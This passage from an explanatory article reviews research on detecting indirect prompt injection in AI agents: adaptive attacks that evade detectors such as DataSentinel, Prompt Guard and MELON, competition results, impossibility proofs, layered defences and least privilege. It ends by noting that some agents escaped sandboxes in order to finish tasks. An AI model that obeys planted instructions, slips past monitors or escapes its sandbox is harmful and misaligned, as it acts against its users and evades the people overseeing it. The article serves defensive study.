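The search and the competition overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the search attempted once. But the best individual among those who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

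Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them that a defence might be running. The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. In one Slack scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard 2. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who tried each version and how often they resubmitted variants of a text that worked.

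Few real attackers may have this much information, especially about a private agent whose owner doesn't publish its instructions or show outsiders a detector's score. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume an attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. They also say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. Still, the median successful search against each of the four filters on Gemini took between 21 and 46 attempts, which one patient person could make.

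### What happens to the detection rate itself

Attack success depends on the agent as well as the detector. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) report both how often attacks succeeded and how often the detectors raised an alarm. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, with agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their attacker had full access to the weights of both the agent and the detector. An optimiser added a string to each planted instruction and adjusted the string to make the agent call the attacker's tool while also making the detector label the text as benign.

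Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks. After optimisation, it caught 1% of the attacks aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Vicuna itself, used as a detector that answered "Yes" or "No", caught 34% of attacks before optimisation and none afterwards.

A third detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it should catch the gibberish that such optimisers often produce. It caught 65% of the strings from an ordinary optimiser. When Zhan and colleagues switched to an optimiser that favours readable text, the detection rate fell to 1%.

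The optimised attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The original attacks had succeeded in only 9% of cases against the Llama agent with no defence, so the optimised strings also made the agent much easier to control. A string usually worked best against the defence it was optimised for. These results come from small, old models and assume more access than an outsider would have to a commercial agent.

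Attackers may not need expertise in optimisation either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the source code of DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, find their hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks in ordinary language. Its abstract reports that attack success rose "by up to 50–60%", but doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A starting rate of 10% would rise to 60–70% on the first reading and to 15–16% on the second. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can help break a published defence, but not of how much it helps.

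### Known-answer detection

DataSentinel uses a method called known-answer detection, which turns a language model's weakness for planted instructions into an alarm. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, describe how it works:

1. The defender chooses a random string as a secret key.
2. Software asks a detector model to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the text it wants to check.
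3. If the model returns the key, the software treats the text as clean.
4. If the model returns anything else, the software assumes that a planted instruction distracted it, and flags the text.

Write g for the detector model, r(k) for the request to repeat the key k, and x for the text. The text passes if

g(r(k) followed by x) = k

An ordinary model produces many false positives and false negatives on this test. DataSentinel therefore trained its detector to be more easily distracted, so that it would fail to return the key whenever a planted instruction was present. This gave nearly perfect results on existing attacks.

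A detector that is itself a language model reads the suspect text as part of its input, so the text can influence the verdict. Known-answer detection is especially vulnerable because it relies on the detector following planted instructions. The training that makes DataSentinel more sensitive to ordinary attacks also gives an attacker who knows the method more control over its answer.

Choudhary and colleagues built an attack on this weakness that required neither access to the model's weights nor an automated search. It reduced the detection rate to as low as 1.5%, and the model behind the application carried out the planted task in up to 88% of cases.

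Nasr and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. Their attacker had to get past DataSentinel and make the application do a different task, such as labelling messages as spam or not spam when the user had asked whether their tone was positive. The hijacked application did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

Small classifiers such as Prompt Guard only calculate a score from the attacker's words. An attacker can't tell them what to reply, but can search for words that get a low score.

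### A behavioural check against the same attackers

Adaptive attackers can reword a text but still need the agent to act, so a monitor that judges actions might seem safer from them. MELON was the only defence of this kind in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Like AttriGuard and AgentSentry, it tests what caused an action. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as caused by the text in those outputs.

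On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON works, and in 95% with the MELON paper and code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped only a little.

People found MELON harder to beat. In one office scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, compared with 0.4% when MELON was running. The competition still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON.

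AttriGuard and AgentSentry change the untrusted text instead of the user's request, so an attack on MELON wouldn't necessarily work on them. But AgentSentry's own adaptive tests included only 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent. A search with hundreds of attempts per case would be a much harder test.

### A public competition on thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with human attackers. Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and government institutes from Britain and the United States. It tested how well models resist injections by themselves, not how well separate detectors find them. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

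An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants wrote one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They could test a text and read the response before submitting the text for judging.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply hid it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and revealed it in its reply in roughly half of those.

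A rate per attempt also doesn't show how much a persistent group can achieve. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios from the main rounds. If those attempts had been independent and evenly spread over the scenarios, the formula above would predict success in about 80% of scenarios, rather than the observed 35%. The calculation is rough because participants could choose what to attack, but it suggests that Opus 4.5 was much harder to break in some scenarios than in others.

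Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. On a few models, successes came faster partway through, probably because someone found an approach that others could reuse. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers seldom know as much about the conversation as the participants did. They didn't study multi-turn attacks. The rates also depend on who took part and how hard they tried.

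### Whether an attack carries over to another model

An attacker without access to the victim's model might prepare an attack on a different one. If the attack fails to transfer, the attacker has to experiment on a model that someone else controls.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides the best evidence of a barrier to adaptive attackers. It tests two automated attacks on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the attack that uses the model's weights succeeded in 24.1% of cases, and the one that uses only its responses succeeded in 45.2%. Attacks optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

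Hofer and colleagues also ran the response-based attack directly on GPT-5. It succeeded in about 5% of cases, and they report at least one success in four attempts in 30% of cases. With an average success rate of 5% per attempt, four attempts could produce a success in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures must come from different attacks or different ways of counting success. GPT-5 was far more resistant than the small models, but an attacker who could query it still succeeded sometimes.

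The competition results show a similar barrier, but only in one direction. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. These rates are approximate because only 44 of the attacks had originally worked on Opus 4.5.

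An attacker who can pay for access to a strong model can develop an attack on it and then use that attack against agents that run on other models. The difficulty of transferring attacks between models therefore mainly stops people who have only a small model to practise on. It helps protect the agent, but not a detector that anyone can download, because the attacker can practise on an exact copy.

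A closed detector has also failed in a real product. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One email from an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected text, but the researchers got past it without having a copy. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said no customers had been affected. A single case can't establish how often the classifier failed.

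### Results for current models

Newer models resist injections much better than those in most of these studies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in an automated test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to be useful.

If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower if Astra's failures come from a few weak spots, or higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. OpenAI trained Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, which is also used in the test. A different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't.

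OpenAI presents this result as an improvement in the model, not in a detector in front of it. Astra's public version also has a monitor that covers all its tool use, but OpenAI designed it to catch misaligned behaviour by the model itself. The injection score doesn't measure how well the monitor works.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a comparison between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, and other models:

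| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would have given about 3%, so here too some cases were harder than others. The table predates Astra and can't be used to rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different tests, so they can't be compared either.

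TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. A model's low failure rate as a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it will resist attacks as an agent.

VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without safeguards, so the setting affected the success rate more than the safeguards did.

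Tests of complete products are becoming more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bug bounty in which Gray Swan invites people to attack agents together with the production software around them. Gray Swan has also repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

The most favourable result for a current agent is in web browsing, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, so it may reflect other safeguards as well as the model. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. But attackers choose their scenarios and will look for ones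 the test left out.

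## Whether complete detection is possible in principle

Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios leaves open whether any detector could catch every injection. A detector that flags everything does so trivially, so a complete detector would have to flag every injection and nothing else. The case against such a detector rests on four premises:

1. Whether a text is an injection depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and what the writer has authority to decide, so the text alone doesn't settle it.
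2. A detector usually has less information than that.
3. People can express one instruction in unlimited ways.
4. A detector cheap enough to run on everything understands less than the agent it protects.

### The same sentence from a manager and a stranger

Suppose an email with an invoice attached says "forward this to accounts". If the user's manager wrote it, and the user has told the agent to act on the manager's requests, the agent should forward it. A stranger might write the same sentence in an email with a forged invoice, hoping that accounts will trust a bill forwarded by a colleague. But another stranger might be a new supplier with a real invoice, which the agent should forward if the user has asked it to pass on all invoices. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the agent shouldn't forward anything, even for the manager.

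Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put this dependence into a definition. Let s be the source of an instruction that led the agent to take action a. Let H(a) be 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has fallen for an indirect injection when

s is not an authenticated source, and H(a) = 0

A recipe website isn't an authenticated source, but its instruction to bake at 350°F is harmless when the user has asked the agent to follow the recipe. An email telling the agent to send out all customer data meets both conditions when the user asked only for a summary.

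The definition is only as precise as H. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe page contains an instruction telling the agent which saved payment method to use for the ingredients. They call this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But they also accept that the purchase serves the user's objective, so H(a) is 1 and their formula allows it. Version B of the bill payment, with the false account number, could be allowed for the same reason.

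Authority over content is also different from authority over the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that a web page's author may decide what the page says but isn't thereby entitled to redefine the user's task. *SoK* (2026), which classifies injections, draws a similar rule from OpenAI's published principles for its models: text from a low-authority channel must not override a higher-authority instruction, however authoritative it sounds.

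Software can often identify the channel a message came through. A mail system can check which domain sent the message, and the agent's software can attach a provenance label that the sender can't alter. A detector could then use the label to treat the manager and the stranger differently. This addresses the simplest version of the problem, but the label doesn't show what the sender is allowed to decide.

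Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 100 scenarios with no attacker. A colleague forwarded an outsider's message and asked the agent to take an internal action that the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and to send the outsider a message that the user hadn't approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A label naming the colleague would have been correct for both requests, so the improvement came from clearly stating the colleague's authority.

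Perfect detection from text alone is impossible because whether a text is an attack can depend on its context. A detector can still catch many attacks from the text, since some texts are suspicious whoever sends them. For example, few legitimate emails tell an assistant to conceal a transfer from its user.

### What the detector doesn't know

A classifier that receives only the email can't determine whether the user asked the agent to forward invoices. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two such classifiers on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one example, the first email claimed that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Prompt Guard distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 with 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

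This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override instructions and these emails contain none. A classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of authorisation. It still couldn't tell a true claim from a false one, and the test didn't cover that distinction.

A detector that scores one tool output at a time can also miss attacks whose parts arrive in separate inputs. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes such attacks, in which the agent combines the parts during its task. To catch them, a detector may have to store earlier inputs and connect them with later ones.

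Giving the detector the user's request and the history of the task helps, and task-alignment checks already use the request. In 300 scenarios from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user delegated some kinds of work to the agent, then the person it was working for asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time without a history of ordinary requests and 7.0% with one. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. But an attacker who can influence early exchanges could use the history to make later requests seem normal.

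A model that has the user's request may still apply it incorrectly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to about half of the paired emails. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to more than 85% of them. Both models were acting as agents rather than detectors, but a detector built on a language model has to make the same judgement.

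### When an attack and a real request look identical

Even a detector with everything the agent knows may lack the fact that matters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof of this, which their example of the travel refund illustrates. In one possible state of the world, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, an attacker invented the approval, and every check available to the agent gives the same result. The agent has identical information in both states, so it must act with the same probability, q, in both. Then

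chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the real refund = q + (1 − q) = 1

An agent that pays 30% of the time carries out 30% of such attacks and blocks 70% of the real refunds. A more capable model can't reduce the sum of these two error rates, because it has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. A signed approval, an external record or a question to the user could let the agent tell the two apart. The researchers argue informally that some ambiguity will remain, because attackers can invent new contexts and each check covers only some of them. This is plausible for a general assistant but less convincing for an agent with one narrow job, where a single reliable record may settle every important decision.

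### Unlimited wordings

Signature rules miss reworded attacks because an attacker can rephrase "Forward this to accounts" as "accounts still needs a copy of this" or "has finance had this yet?"

However, an unlimited number of wordings doesn't by itself rule out detection. One short rule sorts all whole numbers into odd and even, even though there are infinitely many of them. A trained detector is likewise meant to learn a general rule from a limited number of examples. If it represented the meaning of a sentence well enough, it could treat all these requests alike.

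A detector that did so would flag the manager's email as well as the stranger's. The larger obstacle for a detector that understands meaning is therefore that it lacks information about who has authority.

### Detectors that are cheaper than the agent

A small classifier may not recognise an instruction such as "forward this to accounts" when it is written in a rare language or expressed through a complicated chain of references. An agent that follows such text easily can still act on the instruction.

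Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove an extreme version of this. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes and r is a random number. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that anyone else needs about t steps, one after another, so extra computers don't help. The proof works as follows:

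1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its next word. The attacker puts the disguised bits in their place, which yields ordinary-looking text.
3. The target model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
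4. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this text from an innocent one.

The filter in the theorem must also let innocent prompts through, which rules out the trivial solution of blocking everything. The target is a model that Ball and colleagues built for the proof, and they admit it may behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows that some models can't be protected by a faster prompt filter, but not that any model on sale is one of them.

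Two further theorems cover more powerful prompt filters, but they assume the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another covers filters that check the model's output, even ones that run for longer than the model. In that proof, whether an output is harmful depends on information hidden in it that no efficient filter can recover, whereas a payment to a stranger is much easier to recognise.

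Ball and colleagues' setting also differs from indirect injection. They assume an untrusted model whose users want harmful answers, whereas an agent's owner can choose the model and inspect its tool calls. Even if a hidden instruction got past the text filter, the agent would still have to act on it, and a monitor could examine that action.

This matters for the objection that a company could use a larger detector. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter as powerful as the model would make the untrusted model unnecessary. Their argument applies less well to prompt injection, where the model is trustworthy and the danger lies in what it reads. The browser-agent tests showed that asking the same model a separate question about a text can be worthwhile. A small trained detector also raised fewer false alarms in those tests than much larger general models, so a detector with less general understanding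 isn't always worse.

So the fourth premise is mainly about cost, and companies can pay more or find cheaper models. But a larger detector still can't determine whether the head of department approved the refund.

### Programs that no filter can judge

A different kind of limit comes from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that tests even numbers greater than 2 one by one and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Whether the program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians haven't settled. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and saw no forbidden action, but this doesn't show what it would do later.

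*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to the filtering of language model text. By this theorem, if some program behaviours are allowed and others aren't, no general method can correctly sort every program from its code. Language models can receive and write programs, so a filter that must judge text by what a program in it would do has the same limit.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, though they expect the problem to remain hard in practice. Pérez-Acle quantifies this difficulty for programs limited to T steps. A checker can decide every case by running the program, but a checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs.

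Glukhov and colleagues therefore offer a second result for texts of limited length. It concerns a model's output, and it assumes that the model can apply any reversible code that a user describes:

1. Suppose that a filter allows some texts and forbids others.
2. There is then some reversible code that turns a forbidden text into an allowed one.
3. The model could have applied that code, and the user may know how to reverse it.
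4. If an encoded text is as harmful as the original, the filter must forbid the allowed text too.

The same reasoning applies to every allowed text, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. This conclusion depends on treating any text that might hide something as forbidden. By that standard, a filter would have to block a weather report because two people could have agreed on a code that turns it into instructions for a crime. A real filter can allow text that has a small risk of hiding something forbidden.

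The second result is more relevant to stolen data than to planted instructions. An injected agent might encode a confidential file before sending it out, and a filter that looks for confidential wording would miss it. Glukhov and colleagues don't claim that this result rules out filtering a model's inputs. Their argument about inputs relies on undecidability, which has little bearing on a plain sentence such as "forward this to accounts".

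### What the NIST research proved

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Security companies soon cited the proof. In a Darktrace post, *When AI Agents Go Off Script*, Bazalgette (2026) argues for behavioural security by quoting NIST's statement that some prompt will always get an AI system to "disregard its rules".

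NIST's announcement describes a proof and doesn't report any detection rate. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a preprint of the paper that *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. The proof follows a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

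1. Take the infinitely many prompts that a policy forbids, and choose a large number n.
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n.
3. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of this for some x. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then output x.
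4. That search program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a fixed amount, so for large n it is shorter than n. This contradicts the statement it found a proof of.

The checker therefore can't verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. Those statements concern the length of the programs that produce a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without that information. A rule that blocks every prompt containing a certain word works however long those programs are. The published steps don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, although it would be useless in practice.

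The conclusion may still be true of useful guardrails, but the attack studies are better evidence for it than the theorem is. The theorem also doesn't favour Darktrace's approach over fixed rules, because Vassilev counts anomaly detection and audit trails among the guardrails it covers. Any limit it proves for fixed rules would also apply to behavioural monitoring. The paper mainly considers prompts that someone types into a chatbot or agent, and mentions retrieved documents only briefly.

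NIST's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that companies should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find.

### From a worst case to a detection rate

A theorem that some attack must get through does not establish how many will. The detector could miss half of all attacks or one in a billion. The detection rate depends on which attacks people send, which none of these proofs address. Pérez-Acle says that his theorems give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstacle came from deliberately constructed cases rather than typical ones.

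That finding is only partly reassuring, because attackers construct cases deliberately. Malware detection faces the same theoretical limit, yet antivirus software is still useful. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as a field where people work hard to evade detection. Defenders need to know how much effort it takes to find a text that works, and only tests against adaptive attackers can measure that.

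### The NCSC's case against the SQL comparison

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues, without relying on a theorem, that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it in December 2025. He thinks that detectors, special training and labels for untrusted text all try to add a boundary between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He also considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix will arrive.

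He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Engineers can fix the classic vulnerability, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

The argument is about how current models work, and David C presents it as likely, not certain. The lack of a hard boundary between instructions and data doesn't by itself mean that models will fail often. A human clerk also reads both on the same page, and can learn to ignore orders from strangers. Newer models have become much better at resisting injection even without such a boundary, although a persistent attacker can exploit their remaining failures.

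Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would leave part of the problem unsolved. A language model with such a boundary would resist version A but could still pay the forged bill in version B.

David C still considers detection useful. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so logs of failed tool calls may reveal it early. But he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and considers it more important to limit what a system can do after an attack succeeds. He says a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

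## Combining detectors, and controls that do not depend on detection

The NCSC advises limiting the damage on the assumption that some attacks will get past every detector. Layering detectors, which security engineers call defence in depth, works well only if the layers miss different attacks. A common reply to the NCSC's advice, that a company can keep adding imperfect detectors until almost nothing gets through, depends on this condition.

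### What two detectors miss together

Suppose one detector misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 30% of 20%, or 6%. Otherwise, the combined miss rate can range from 0%, if the second detector catches every attack the first misses, to 20%, if it catches none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two detectors that check the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

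p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With miss rates of 20% and 30%, a correlation of 0.4 raises the combined miss rate from 6% to about 13%.

False alarms also add up. If either alarm blocks the task, independent false-positive rates of 1% and 2% combine to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. If a company instead blocked only when both detectors raised an alarm, false positives would fall to 0.02%, again assuming independent errors, but the pair would miss 44% of attacks. A fair test of the either-alarm pair would compare it with a single detector set to a 3% false-positive rate, because lowering one detector's threshold also catches more attacks.

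In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 regular expressions from AgentTrust, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
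| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge together missed about as many dangerous actions as they would if their errors were independent, while the two judges together missed nearly five times as many as independent errors would produce. Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions, so using a second vendor's model gained little. Improving one check can also fail to help. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but a stack that already had three judges caught no more dangerous actions than before.

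The good result for rules and a judge may not carry over to other systems. All the cases came from the AgentTrust project, which also wrote the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of the cases about cloud services and similar systems, which the standard rules don't cover. Every check missed most cases in another team's collection of risky code, and the overlap between rules and judges there was about halfway between independence and the maximum. Yang says that finding no correlation in the main test doesn't establish independence.

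Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven jailbreak safeguards as a whole. Estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how many attacks got through the stack in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, when it actually refused 83%. A company therefore has to test the whole stack, on legitimate work as well as on attacks.

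### A content detector and a behavioural monitor together

Both of Yang's checks examine the proposed action. A detector that scans incoming text and a monitor that evaluates actions use different information, so they seem more likely than Yang's two checks to miss different attacks.

*LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports a test on AgentDojo that combined two detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to look for signs that an attacker has changed the agent's goal. Attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. The attacks were static and mostly of one type. The result also doesn't show how often both detectors missed the same attack, because agents ignore some attacks that no detector flags.

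*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a similar gain for multi-agent systems. A combined defence that screened text, looked for unusual behaviour, restricted agents' privileges and signed the messages between them cut injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Some of the remaining attacks adapted to the defence by putting instructions in formats the screening didn't flag.

An adaptive attacker looks for the cases that both detectors miss. With scores f₁ and f₂ and thresholds t₁ and t₂, the attacker needs one text x for which

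f₁(x) ≤ t₁, f₂(x) ≤ t₂, and the agent does what the attacker wants

A second detector blocks some of the texts that would have worked, so an attacker usually has to search longer for one that gets through. But a combined miss rate measured on static attacks doesn't reliably predict how well an adaptive attacker will do. Task tampering is an obvious method for such an attacker to try, since a plausible false statement can pass a text detector and the resulting action can still serve the user's request.

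In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, how well the defences worked depended heavily on the attack. One detector separated ordinary harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUC of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts that an optimiser had adapted to it. Their best safeguard cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard.

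### Giving the agent less power

Some controls work even when nobody recognises the attack. The oldest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that pays bills needs to read invoices and make payments, but it may not need to add new payees, forward email or pay more than a set amount. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

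The same principle applies to what the agent reads. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs one email address but calls a tool that also returns a phone number, a description and comments. Each extra field gives an attacker another place to plant text.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) shows why limits in the tools matter even when a model resists most attacks. In its tests, Claude and the current GPT-5.6 models refused every blatant injection, while earlier GPT and Gemini configurations complied in 18 of 36 and 27 of 36 cases. A company that changed models could therefore have a very different failure rate. When the attack looked like an ordinary business request, some models declined it, but all 26 that attempted it succeeded because the tool's interface allowed the request.

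*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several levels of restriction on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary software checked every tool call before it ran. The strictest version gave the agent permissions for one task only and restricted where confidential data could go. Each attack success rate below comes from 156 runs with static attacks, and each completion rate comes from 78 runs without an attack.

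| Control | Attack success, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B | Clean tasks completed, 1.5B | Clean tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions for one task | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
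| Task permissions, marked text and a detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

A list of allowed tools did little to stop attacks, because many of them misuse a tool the task requires. Limits on the tools' arguments helped much more. The simple and strict checks performed about equally here, but only because the attacks didn't adapt to them. In a separate test of 33 ways to write a harmful call, the simple checks would have allowed 18, the strict checks 6, and the task permissions 1.

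The smaller model completed more tasks with restrictions than without them, because the restrictions blocked unauthorised actions it took on its own. Adding the detector lowered its completion rate from 71% to 44%. On the larger model, the detector stopped the attacks that the task permissions had allowed, without measurably reducing task completion. All of those attacks came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false statement in a report. A rule about tools and recipients can't prevent this, because the agent had permission to write the report.

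### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent's process can reach. If an injection makes the agent run a destructive command, the command can affect only what the sandbox lets it reach. An article by the security company Sophos in SC Media reports that most software for running agents now offers a sandbox, but often leaves it off by default. Agents have also escaped from sandboxes. In some cases no attacker was involved, and the agent escaped because it couldn't finish its task inside.

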